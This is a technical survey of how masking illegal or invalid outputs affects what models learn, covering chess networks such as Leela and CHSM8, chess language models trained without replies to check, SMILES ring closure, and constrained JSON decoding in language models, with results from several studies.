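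Trevor G saw problems with masking too. If a move is rarely legal, its score might be noisy when it is legal, because few training steps have corrected it. Regularization, which shrinks all weights slightly during training, would also keep acting on a move's weights while the mask blocked its gradient. A masked move's logit can therefore drift because of regularization alone, without reflecting anything about the game. Trevor G thought that training on illegal moves might help the network understand the board, or that masking might remove an "illegal move bias", and had found some evidence of both in small experiments with Othello and Connect Four, but warned that neither effect would necessarily carry over to Leela.

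In a later discussion, *Policy training in Alpha Zero, LC0*, chrisw (2018) made a more explicit case for the teaching effect. He argued that the network learns how the pieces move from the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in its targets, although it never receives that information as an input. A developer called trulses had tried training with and without the mask. In both cases the first layer developed filters resembling maps of the squares each piece attacks, and trulses saw "no discernible difference in strength".

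That is a recollection without numbers, but it is the most relevant evidence in the dispute because it compares the playing strength of both methods. It is also plausible. To rank the legal moves, a network has to work out which pieces are under attack and which squares are defended, which is most of what it would need to tell legal moves from illegal ones. Training it to recognize illegal moves may therefore teach it little and use little capacity.

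### What Leela's networks do now

Leela still masks illegal moves during its search, according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, but its training appears to have changed since Lyashuk's reply. Monroe and Chalmers, who built transformer networks for the project, mask illegal moves in the training softmax to make training more stable (*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, 2024). The *Move Prediction* guide for lczerolens, a separate library for analysing Leela's networks, tells users to look for the top move among legal moves only, because most of the networks are "trained only on legal moves". That phrase is ambiguous, since the training targets contain only legal moves whether or not illegal moves are masked. But the advice would be mostly unnecessary if illegal moves always had very low scores. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) likewise defines the policy of a released Leela network as its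 move scores restricted to the legal moves.

Lyashuk's statement about low probabilities therefore shouldn't be applied to a recent Leela network without checking how that network was trained.

Monroe and Chalmers also provide some evidence that a network can learn how pieces move without zero targets. Most of the attention heads in their networks, the components that pass information between squares, specialise in the movement of one kind of piece. One head links each square to the pieces that can move there. These patterns developed without direct pressure on illegal moves. There is no otherwise identical unmasked network to compare with, so zero targets might still have produced them sooner or more precisely.

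The newer design also changes where hidden scores come from. In the µRTS agents, an action masked throughout training kept its random initial weights. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a move's score from two vectors, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it reaches. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores, of which 2,304 are for moves no piece can ever make, because they fit neither a queen's move nor a knight's. For example, the score for the impossible move from a1 to b4 combines the departure vector of a1 with the arrival vector of b4. Training adjusts both vectors to fit other moves, so under a mask this score changes throughout training without ever having a target. It is a by-product of learning, but it is no better than a leftover initial value as evidence of what the network has learned about a1 and b4.

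### A direct comparison in CHSM8

Badanin (2026) compared the two training methods in *CHSM8*. CHSM8 is a chess model that learns from human games and follows written instructions about playing style. It has separate output heads for the departure square, arrival square, piece type and promotion choice, instead of one long list of moves. The loss is the sum of the heads' cross-entropies.

Badanin trained small versions with 47.7 million parameters for 30 minutes each. One had no special treatment of illegal choices, so the ordinary loss lowered their probability. In another, a hard mask removed illegal choices from the softmax during training. Others had an added penalty on the probability of illegal choices, similar to the loss that Lassoued and colleagues proposed for scheduling. In a second round, Badanin tried larger penalties with the final architecture. He always computed the validation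 loss without a mask. The two rounds used different models, so losses are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment of illegal choices in training | Unmasked loss, small model | Unmasked loss, final architecture |
|---|---|---|
| No legality term | 3.339 | – |
| Hard mask | 6.427 | – |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 3.338 | – |
| Penalty, weight 0.5 | 3.335 | 3.304 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | – | 3.313 |
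| Penalty, weight 2 | – | 3.326 |
| Penalty, weight 4 | – | 3.333 |

The hard mask nearly doubled the loss. Badanin's explanation is that the masked model "never learns to suppress illegal options itself", and the decomposition allows a rough estimate of how much probability those options had. With several heads, the unmasked loss is the masked loss minus the sum of the logarithms of each head's permitted mass. The gap between the hard mask and no legality term is 3.09 nats. Assume that the two models would have had similar masked losses, and that the model without a legality term put nearly all its probability on permitted choices. The permitted mass of the hard-masked model, multiplied across its heads, is then

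$$e^{-3.09} \approx 0.05$$

This would be the result if, for example, each of the three masked heads had a permitted mass of about 36%. The estimate is calculated from the reported losses, and Badanin did not measure it. The hard-masked model's permitted mass was below 5% if it ranked permitted choices better than the other model, as it was trained to do, and higher if it ranked them worse.

Even 5% is surprisingly low. If a player has twelve pieces, including at least one of each type, a model that spread its probability evenly would put 12/64 of it on permitted departure squares and 52/64 on permitted arrival squares, for a combined permitted mass of about 15%. Masked training may therefore have made the part of the output hidden by the mask worse than no training would have. A likely cause is the spillover seen in Craftax. A pawn often moves from e2, so training raises the score of e2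 as a departure square, but once the pawn has gone, the mask blocks the updates that would lower that score.

The 5% is also a geometric mean, which a few positions with very little permitted mass can pull down sharply. If the permitted mass were 0.5 in half the positions and 0.004 in the rest, the geometric mean would be about 0.045, but the ordinary average would be about 0.25. So the estimate doesn't mean that the model would make a permitted choice only one time in twenty.

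Each result comes from a single random seed. A 3-nat difference is too large for the choice of seed to matter much, but the 0.5 penalty improves the result by only 0.004 nats, which could easily be noise. There is little reason to expect a large improvement, because the ordinary loss already contains the $-\log\alpha$ term for each head. Badanin used this penalty for the full training run anyway, and restricted the finished model to legal moves during play.

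The comparison doesn't settle the argument about playing strength. The hard-masked model's unmasked loss includes a penalty for probability on illegal moves, which the mask would remove in a real game, so the model could have the worst loss in the table and still play well. A fair test would compare the models' masked losses or have them play each other, and Badanin reports neither for the hard-masked model.

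The masks were also partial. They checked whether the player had a piece on the departure square, whether the arrival square was free of the player's own pieces, and whether the type of piece was still on the board. They did not check whether that piece could make that move, so a permitted mass of 100% can still include many illegal moves.

CHSM8 cannot avoid putting some probability on illegal moves, because its heads assign probabilities independently. Suppose the two best first moves are the pawn from e2 to e4 and the knight from g1 to f3, each with a target of 50%. The best match to these targets is for each head to split its probability evenly, between e2 and g1, between e4 and f3, and between pawn and knight. That gives eight combinations with a probability of 12.5% each, and only two are legal. A model that had learned both moves perfectly would still put 75% of its probability on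 illegal ones, such as moving a knight from e2 to f3. Training against illegal moves could remove that 75% only by giving up one of the two good moves.

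## Chess models never trained to answer a check

The board-game networks described so far trained on every kind of position and differed in how the loss treated illegal moves. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games, but for some of the models they left replies to a check out of the loss.

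A check is a direct attack on the king. The player must end it at once by moving the king to safety, capturing the attacker or putting a piece in between, so many normally legal moves are illegal that turn. A model never trained on replies to check gave about half its probability in these positions to moves that left the king under attack. It still ranked the legal replies almost as well as a normally trained model did.

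### Dropping positions from the loss

The models read a game as a sequence of tokens, one per move, and predict each move from the ones before it. Marosi and Antal call their method target thinning. It gives every move a switch $k_t$, which is 1 if the move counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t k_t}\sum_t k_t \log \pi(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the move the player made. Replies to check are about 7% of all moves, and a fraction $f$ of them keep $k_t = 1$. All other moves always count. A fully supervised model has $f = 1$ and a never-supervised model has $f = 0$.

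The dropped replies stay in the text, and the model still reads them when it predicts later moves. It has to work out where they leave the pieces, so training can still improve how it represents positions with a check. But no update depends on how well the model predicted the replies themselves.

An action mask blocks the gradient only for the actions it hides. Target thinning leaves every move in the softmax, but when it drops a reply, the gradient there is zero for the logits of all moves, legal and illegal. With $f = 0$, the model's predictions in check therefore come from weights trained on other positions.

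### Half the probability ignores the check

The researchers took 8,313 in-check positions from 2,000 games outside the training data and sorted every possible output by legality. At the end of training, a never-supervised model with 64 million parameters put 0.48 of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 0.02 for a fully supervised model of the same size. The never-supervised model put 0.44 on legal replies and 0.08 on other mistakes, such as moving the king to another attacked square, so its disallowed mass was 0.56.

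The player had at least two legal replies in 7,149 of these positions. The never-supervised model's most probable legal reply matched the human's move in 64% of them, compared with 68% for the fully supervised model and 30% for a random legal reply. Its improvement over chance was about nine tenths of the supervised model's. If illegal moves were masked and each model played its most probable remaining move, the two would match the human about equally often.

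That figure accurately predicts how often the model would play an illegal move if it sampled without a mask, but it is a misleading measure of what the model has learned about chess. Most of the illegal probability is on moves that would be legal on the same board without the check, which suggests that the model is applying what it learned from ordinary positions.

Once the loss on other positions had fallen below 2.2 nats, the share of probability on moves that ignore the check stayed between 0.46 and 0.50 with further training, in both model sizes measured. Over part of the same period, the 64M model's top legal reply improved from matching the human's move in about 59% of positions to 64%. If the illegal probability measured general ignorance of chess, it should have fallen as the model improved.

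Marosi and Antal explain the habit with a weighted average. Positions with and without a check can look similar in the network's internal representation, so both influence its prediction. Let $\pi_S$ be the distribution of human moves in similar in-check positions and $\pi_R$ the distribution in similar positions from the rest of the games. If $\tau$ is the weight of the second group relative to the first, the model's probability for a move $m$ is

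$$\pi_f(m) = \frac{f\,\pi_S(m) + \tau\,\pi_R(m)}{f + \tau}$$

The measurements for the 64M model imply that $\tau$ is roughly 0.03. With full supervision, the other positions have only 3% of the total weight, so moves that ignore the check should get about 0.03 × 0.48 ≈ 0.014, close to the observed 0.02. If training keeps a tenth of the replies, the other positions have 23% of the weight and these moves get about 0.11. If training keeps none, the other positions have all the weight, however small $\tau$ is, and these moves get the full 0.48.

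This relation predicted the results of partly supervised chess models without being fitted to them. Its predictions were within 0.04 logits for models with 9.7 million parameters and within 0.09 for models with 64 million. It describes replies to check well but is not a general law, since it missed by 0.26 to 1.7 logits on six skills in other domains.

### Games in which nobody gives check

A model never trained to answer a check still receives thousands of replies to check as input, and might learn something from them. In a stricter test, Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without checks. These make up 9.1% of games and tend to be short, averaging 43 moves compared with 70 for the others. They then tested the models at the first check in 1,704 new games, so no check had appeared earlier in the training text or the test game. The columns give the number of parameters.

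| | 9.7M | 24M | 64M | 163M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on legal replies: check-free training | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Fully supervised | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Top legal reply is the move played: check-free training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Fully supervised | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Legal move preferred on both paired boards: check-free training | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
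| Fully supervised | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models never trained to answer a check ranked the legal replies nearly as well as the fully supervised models did. Always choosing the legal reply that is most common in the training games would match the human's move only 41% of the time, so how common a move is explains only part of their performance.

But the ranking test makes the task easier, because the researchers discard the illegal moves before comparing the model's preferences. The paired boards test whether the model can recognise illegal moves itself. In each pair, the same piece stands on the same square and has the same two quiet moves available. Only the first move ends the check on one board, and only the second does on the other. The move that leaves the king under attack is illegal. A model scores only if it prefers the legal move on both boards, so one that always prefers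 the same move scores zero, and one that chose at random would average 0.25.

The check-free models scored between 0.65 and 0.78, so they had learned something about ending a check without training on one. Many of the 18,701 pairs reuse the same games, and the scores fall to between 0.57 and 0.72 when each game appears in only one pair. In another comparison, a piece other than the king could either block the check or make a quiet move that left the king attacked. The 9.7M model ranked the block higher 77% of the time, compared with 56% for a ranking based on how common the moves are.

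Some of this knowledge probably comes from other rules about the king's safety. Even without a check, a player can't move the king to an attacked square or move a pinned piece. Marosi and Antal removed training on positions where these rules forbid a move. This reduced their estimate of the contribution from the rest of the games by 63%, compared with 19% and 33% when they removed random groups of positions.

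The fully supervised models still scored much higher on the paired boards, at 0.93 to 0.97. The check-free models had therefore learned almost completely which legal reply is best, but only partly which replies are legal. Habit explains much of the probability they put on illegal moves, and gaps in what they learned about checks explain some of the rest.

### How quickly the probability moves

Marosi and Antal also put replies to check back into the loss of trained models. In the 64M model, the probability of moves that ignore the check fell from 0.48 to 0.14 within eight training steps. The probability of legal king moves rose from 0.20 to 0.47, and the total for all legal replies rose from 0.44 to 0.73. These steps covered about a million tokens, of which roughly 74,000 were replies to check. That is 0.9% of the tokens a new model needs to reach a total probability of 0.6 on legal replies.

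The ranking of the legal replies barely changed, and the top-ranked reply still matched the human's move in 62–64% of positions. The new training mostly moved probability from illegal moves to legal ones that the model could already rank.

The never-supervised models' head start was specific to chess. To test whether they would learn any new rule quickly, the researchers replaced the moves in replies to check with other moves, using one fixed table of substitutions. New models learned this scrambled rule about as fast as the real one, but never-supervised models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one.

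The models had not already learned the full rule that every move leaving the king attacked is illegal, though. Training the 9.7M check-free model on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked because knights jump, raised its probability of a legal reply to new knight checks from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 0.39 to 0.35, the same small drop as after training on ordinary moves. Training the model on forced blocks instead raised the probability to 0.89 in those positions but did not help with knight checks. If the model had already learned the full rule, either kind of training should have helped with both. Each result comes from a single run.

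An older experiment also found that blocks and captures are harder to learn than king moves. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a model on 200,000 complete games, checks included, and had it predict where a given piece would move next. The model left the king under attack in 7 of 26 cases when another piece had to answer a check, and in 1 of 27 when the king had to move.

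The reason a model gives legal replies a low probability also affects how quickly training can raise it. Marosi and Antal compared never-supervised models with models that had learned to answer checks and then lost the skill, through further training without such replies or through deliberate unlearning. Starting from the same probability of legal replies, the never-supervised models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach 0.6. The models that had lost the skill still had most of what they needed to answer checks. The same may be true of facts a developer has tried to remove from a model.

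### Molecules whose rings never closed

The same method had a more extreme effect on models that write SMILES, a notation for molecules as text. SMILES marks a ring by putting the same digit after the two atoms where it joins, so a ring of six carbon atoms is C1CCCCC1. The first 1 opens the ring and the second closes it. Marosi and Antal dropped all closing digits from the loss of a 9.7M model. Where a ring should close, the model gave the correct digit an average probability of 0.0004 and usually predicted another atom.

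Chess models never trained to answer a check still gave legal replies a probability of nearly one half. The result likely differs from that for ring-closing digits because a legal reply to a check is often a normal move that training on other boards makes more probable. While ring 1 is open, however, the digit 1 can only close it. Dropping the closing digits from the loss removes every place inside the ring where 1 is correct and keeps all the places where it is wrong. Training therefore lowers the digit's probability throughout the ring, including at the one place where it belongs, much as unmasked training suppressed descending on staircases in Craftax.

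Once the loss included closing digits again, the correct digit's probability rose to 0.04 after one training step and 0.36 after two, with only about 3,400 closing digits in those two steps. This jump shows that the earlier value of 0.0004 was a poor measure of how much training the model still needed. It doesn't prove that the model already knew where rings close, because the model may also have started to write the digit where the ring should stay open. Across the domains in the study, among models that scored close to the minimum on a withheld skill, comparing two models' scores correctly predicted which would need more training in only 53% of pairs.

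### Unfamiliar boards

Habits learned from other positions can also produce the right behavior in kinds of positions that were missing from training. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270M-parameter network to predict the best move on about 525 million boards. They first removed boards with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and boards where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. In the tests, they did not mask illegal moves, and they counted how often the network's most probable move was legal.

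| Test boards | Top move legal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles and test positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces | 99.6% |
| Other boards with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Other boards with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions from the variant Chess960 | 96.5% |
| Kings with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% |

Even on the extreme boards in the last row, the network usually chose a legal move, although its choice matched the chess engine Stockfish's best move only 2% of the time. Its training included no such boards, just as Marosi and Antal's included no replies to check, but it did cover every rule that applies on them. A knight moves the same way however many other knights there are. Choosing a move as if the board were familiar therefore usually gives a legal move here, but often gives an illegal one in check.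 The network's four illegal moves on the unusual puzzles support this explanation, because all of them involved pinned pieces, which also can't make moves that would otherwise be legal. It avoided this mistake on the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece.

The top move reveals little about the rest of the distribution, so Mészáros and colleagues also tracked the total probability of all legal moves during training. On both ordinary and unusual puzzles, the network's top move became reliably legal before the total rose. By the end, all the curves were close to 1. They interpret the rising total as the network learning to identify all the legal moves. But a network that put 99% of its probability on one legal move would have a total of at least 0.99 even if it couldn't identify any of the others, and training on a single best move per board encourages such concentration. The curves cover only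 puzzles, so they don't show how much probability the network put on illegal moves on the boards crowded with knights.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) reports that general-purpose language models proposed illegal moves much more often on unfamiliar boards. With reasoning at its lowest setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of well-known opening positions, 8.2% of positions after ten random moves by each side, and 51.6% of positions with pieces scattered at random. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2%, 17% and 72%, although these include answers in invalid notation. More reasoning reduced illegal moves in GPT-5, the one model tested at two settings. Scattered pieces can leave the player in check from the start, so these boards may combine an unfamiliar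 layout with check, the situation in which a model's usual move choices fail most often.

A model can also look reliable because its test games stay close to its training games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess models on large datasets, and 99.75–99.98% of the models' moves in test games were legal. They then had the models play Black against programs that always made legal moves but tried to provoke illegal replies. The most successful program chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

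This program provoked an illegal move from a model trained on 16 million human games in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings. After random openings of 10, 20 and 30 moves per player, it succeeded in 67%, 79% and 86% of games. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 11% of games after familiar openings and 24%, 36% and 50% after the random ones. The probability of an illegal move was therefore useful evidence even while the model's top choice was still legal, because the program could use it to steer towards positions where the model would play an illegal move.

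## Language models held to a required format

Software that expects JSON can't parse prose, so developers often run language models with constrained decoding, which masks every token that would break the format. If the model puts little probability on the permitted tokens at some point, it would probably have broken the format without the mask. It may tend to answer in prose, have misinterpreted the instruction, split the text into different tokens, or be unable to answer.

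Language models normally train without such a mask, and the training loss depends on every token's score at every position. A high hidden probability on "Ok" was therefore learned in training, unlike the logits that the masked agents in µRTS give to invalid actions.

### Masking each token or rejecting whole outputs

Constrained decoding masks forbidden tokens at each generation step. The permitted tokens depend on the text so far (the prefix), so the permitted mass $\alpha$ varies with the prefix.

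Rejection sampling is the obvious alternative to masking. The model writes whole outputs without a mask, and the software discards the invalid ones. This keeps the valid outputs in the same proportions as in the unmasked model, but it can be very slow. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that if each token breaks the rules with probability $p$, a valid output of $d$ tokens takes $1/(1-p)^d$ attempts on average. With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, that is about 150 attempts.

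*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two methods differ, using a model that writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. An output is valid if it contains exactly one 1.

| Valid output | Unmasked probability | Permitted mass at each step | Rejection sampling | Masking each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
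| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The mask leaves 0 and 1 each with probability 1/2 as the first digit, although 0 leads to two valid outputs and 1 leads only to 100. The output 100 therefore gets probability 1/2.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give the general formula. For two valid outputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\frac{P_{\text{mask}}(x)}{P_{\text{mask}}(y)} = \frac{P(x)}{P(y)} \cdot \frac{\prod_t \alpha(y_{<t})}{\prod_t \alpha(x_{<t})}$$

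where $x_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$. Rejection sampling would give only the first fraction. The second fraction favours outputs with low permitted mass along the way, which are the ones the model was least inclined to finish.

Their main example is a programmer who wants the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gives 57% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, and 19% to `linalg.matrix_rank`, which is correct. It gives only 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which exists but computes something else. The mask allows "matrix" as a beginning because `matrix_power` also begins that way. But after "matrix_", the model puts 99.6% of its probability on "rank". The mask blocks "rank", so the next token must come from the remaining 0.4%, most of which is on "power". Masked decoding therefore chooses `matrix_power` 58% of the time and the correct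 function 20% of the time.

The same thing happens in ordinary prose. Melcer and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to summarise the history of AI without the letter A and masked every token containing it. The model wrote of scientists "investiging computionl modeles" because it had already started words that needed the letter when the mask blocked it.

### Weighting tokens by the chance of a valid ending

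An exact correction exists in principle. Let $g$ be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from a given prefix, would finish with a valid output. Work on grammars calls this expected future grammaticality. By Bayes' rule, the next token should have probability

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{valid}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, g(x_{\le t})$$

A plain mask treats $g$ as 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however improbable. In the three-digit example, $g$ is 1/2 after a first digit of 0 and 1/4 after a first digit of 1. Weighting the first digit's probabilities by these values gives 2/3 and 1/3, so each of the three outputs gets its correct probability of 1/3.

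Computing $g$ exactly would require summing over every possible ending. Melcer and colleagues describe ASAp, a method that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 for learning $g$ from invalid outputs. ASAp first draws an output from the model's own distribution. If the output is invalid, ASAp subtracts its probability from every prefix that led to it and draws again, so it never produces the same invalid output twice. The estimates approach the true $g$ as ASAp finds more invalid outputs, but when many are possible, it is nearly as slow as rejection sampling. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one database query under a full SQL grammar.

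Later methods accept some error or add a cheaper estimate:

- AdapTrack checks every possible next token at each step, updates $g$ for the earlier prefixes and goes back if a choice now looks poor. In the PyTorch example, it keeps the opening "matrix" with a probability of only about 0.9%.
- Melcer and colleagues' method also goes back after an error but keeps most of the text. In a test that banned eight of 27 equally likely strings, its KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.15, against 0.38 for masking and 0.001 for ASAp.
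- Dang and colleagues run several partial outputs in parallel. They weight each one to undo the mask's distortion, then copy the heavily weighted outputs and drop others. A small statistical model of the language model can also estimate which prefixes are likely to end well.
- *The Parser Already Knows* uses a logistic regression to correct for future grammaticality. It took 3–4 seconds on the SQL grammar that took ASAp 84 minutes.

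The gains depend on how often a promising beginning leads to a dead end. Li and colleagues report relative improvements over masking of up to 361% on a synthetic test and 39% on code from GitHub, both built around functions whose names had changed, as in the PyTorch example. On two general programming benchmarks, the largest relative improvements were 7.8% and 6.4%.

On a benchmark of SQL queries, Dang and colleagues raised accuracy from 59.8% with one masked output to 67.2% with eight weighted ones. Their look-ahead estimate raised it to 69.1%, but generation with such an estimate took at least three times as long as without constraints. With only one output, the look-ahead version scored 56.2%, lower than the plain mask.

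Masking doesn't guarantee a valid output within a length limit, since a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. In Dang and colleagues' function-calling test, 95.3% of masked JSON outputs were valid when they ran four in parallel. Blocking any token that would leave too few tokens to finish the output raised this to 100% with almost no overhead.

### An improbable opening brace

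Reddy and colleagues measured permitted mass in models answering mathematics problems. In one example, a model had to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ and return only a JSON object with one field for the answer. Permitted mass stayed below 0.53 at every token and was near zero for the first few, because the model would have answered in prose. Under the mask, it answered 27, the value of $2x-1$, instead of the correct answer, 14.

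They attribute such errors to a "projection tax", the sum of $\log(1/\alpha)$ over the output. On average, this sum equals the KL divergence between the masked distribution $q$ and the model's own distribution $p$. But that divergence has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \log\frac{1}{P(\text{valid})} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{valid}})$$

Here $p_{\text{valid}}$ is the distribution that rejection sampling would give. The first part arises with any method that produces only valid outputs, while the second comes from masking one token at a time. In the three-digit example, the first part is 0.98 nats and the second is 0.06, for a total of 1.04.

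If every valid output has to start with the same brace, the brace's low probability affects only the first part. That probability appears in both products in the AdapTrack formula and cancels. A perfect rejection sampler would start with the same brace and continue with the same probabilities, so better sampling can't repair an answer that went wrong because the model had to begin in JSON. In the equation example, the model probably made the error because the format left no room for working, since 27 is the value it would have reached halfway through.

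Reddy and colleagues' remedy changes the context instead. In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the JSON under a mask with the draft in its input. Counting only answers that were both correct and valid, average accuracy across six models and four tasks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1B model went from 15.2% to 39.0%. The table gives results for MATH500, a harder set.

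| Model size | 1B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted mass, mask only | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Permitted mass, with draft | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy, mask only | 6.6% | 13.0% | 31.6% | 41.4% | 27.4% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy, with draft | 12.6% | 32.6% | 43.0% | 52.8% | 33.4% | 57.2% |

Drafts raised both permitted mass and accuracy in every model. The paper's figures contradict its claim that models with larger rises in permitted mass also had larger rises in accuracy. The 1B model had by far the largest rise in mass, 0.36, but tied for the smallest gain in accuracy, 6 points. The 3B model had the smallest rise in mass, 0.05, but its accuracy rose 11.4 points.

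Permitted mass shows how easily a draft goes into JSON, but it is nearly useless for judging whether the draft is right. Its link to correctness seems stronger within a model, where Reddy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between the logarithm of permitted mass and correctness across drafts. But when they had the models generate five drafts and kept the one with the highest permitted mass, the 3B and 8B models scored 47.0% and 35.2%, compared with 46.8% and 35.0% for a single draft. A majority vote among the drafts scored 50.0% and 39.4%.

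Some of the benefit comes from more space to write. When both methods had 600 tokens in total, the 1.5B model gained 3.4 points on MATH500, compared with about 23 points without that limit.

### Why studies disagree about the harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach nearly the opposite verdict, that a suitable mask preserves or improves accuracy. Their proof is short. Hold the prompt and the reasoning before the answer fixed, and suppose the mask permits the correct answer $y^*$. Then

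$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t \alpha(y^*_{<t})} \ge P(y^*)$$

because no permitted mass exceeds 1. Low permitted mass along the correct answer's path, which Reddy and colleagues treat as damage, here makes the improvement larger. The wrong valid answers may gain even more, as `matrix_power` did, but they take that probability from invalid outputs, and Nguyen and colleagues already count those as wrong.

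That scoring rule explains much of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues used a test on MATH500 to conclude that masking causes most of the loss. The test counted correct answers whether or not the JSON was valid. Their main results, which require both a correct answer and valid JSON, look very different.

| MATH500, format described in the prompt | 1B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
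| No mask, correct answer in any form | 20.6% | 41.4% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 38.0% | 70.8% |
| No mask, correct and valid | 6.4% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 40.4% | 27.0% | 47.0% |
| Mask, correct and valid | 6.0% | 15.0% | 33.4% | 43.6% | 28.6% | 47.6% |

Masked scores are 9 to 28 points below those in the first row, but they are usually slightly above those in the second row and never far below them. The unmasked model is therefore better when a person reads the answers, while masking works at least as well when a program needs JSON.

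The mask still recovered very few of the correct but invalid answers, possibly because MATH500 answers often contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas whose backslashes are special characters in JSON. On GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers, the mask raised the 1.5B model's score from 13.3% to 49.4% under the strict rule.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately in six open-weight models, using four formats and three reasoning tests. They counted correct answers even when the format was broken. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask often had a larger effect on mathematics in JSON, lowering accuracy by about 6 points for the two Qwen3 models and 11 for SmolLM3-3B. They also found that automatic extraction missed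 correct mathematical answers surrounded by markup, so they used another language model as a judge. Differences in scoring may therefore explain part of the large losses that Reddy and colleagues measured.

In this study too, when models answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

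The proof's other conditions can fail as well. Lee and colleagues left out tests that applied a mask without mentioning the format in the prompt, because the output was incoherent. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Nguyen and colleagues asked for film reviews to be labeled "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only synonyms of those words. One model's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

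The result for Reddy and colleagues' 14B model is harder to explain. Its strict score on GSM8K fell from 91.1% without the mask to 86.4% with it. The mask should not lower the score if the prompt was the same and the mask permitted everything the scorer accepted, so one of those conditions probably failed.

The two positions are compatible. A mask can't lower the rate of correct, valid answers if the prompt specifies the same format, the mask permits every answer that counts as correct, and the length limit leaves room for the output to finish. But a masked model can still do much worse than the same model answering freely, especially if the format requires the answer before the reasoning.

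### Finding the cause of a low permitted mass

When a chat model assigns low probability to an opening brace, the best first guess is a preference for another format. In Nguyen and colleagues' GSM8K results, Gemma 2 9B produced valid output for only 0.2% of problems when asked, without a mask, to put its reasoning and answer in JSON. When asked to reason freely and then give JSON, it produced valid output for 99.8%. With JSON enforced from the first token, it solved 86.7% of the problems. The model could therefore write JSON and do the mathematics, so the 0.2% rate was not due to an inability to do either.

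Some of the failures that Nguyen and colleagues describe began with prose and ended with JSON. Others were correct JSON inside a code fence, the marks that chat programs use to display code. A model may write a code fence because it interprets "answer in JSON" in its usual chat sense, so a misunderstood instruction and a preferred format can look the same until the prompt explicitly rules out the fence.

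High probability on permitted outputs doesn't show that a model can do the task, either. When SmolLM3-3B had to join the last letters of eight names, 97.6% of its JSON outputs were valid without a mask, but none were correct. When it reasoned freely first, it got 14% right.

Tokenisation can lower the permitted mass even when the text the model would write is valid. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, give the example of "({", which is one token for their model but spans two pieces of their grammar. A mask that allows only the first piece blocks this token, even though the program may need both characters. Their repair, token healing, accepts a last token that fits the piece only partly. The software then removes that token and requires the next one to begin with the part that fitted, so the model can write "({" again and continue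 into the next piece. They also note that a model trained on complete programs almost never predicts a stop token partway through one. When software generates a program piece by piece and expects a stop after each piece, low mass on stopping therefore reflects only the model's training on complete programs.

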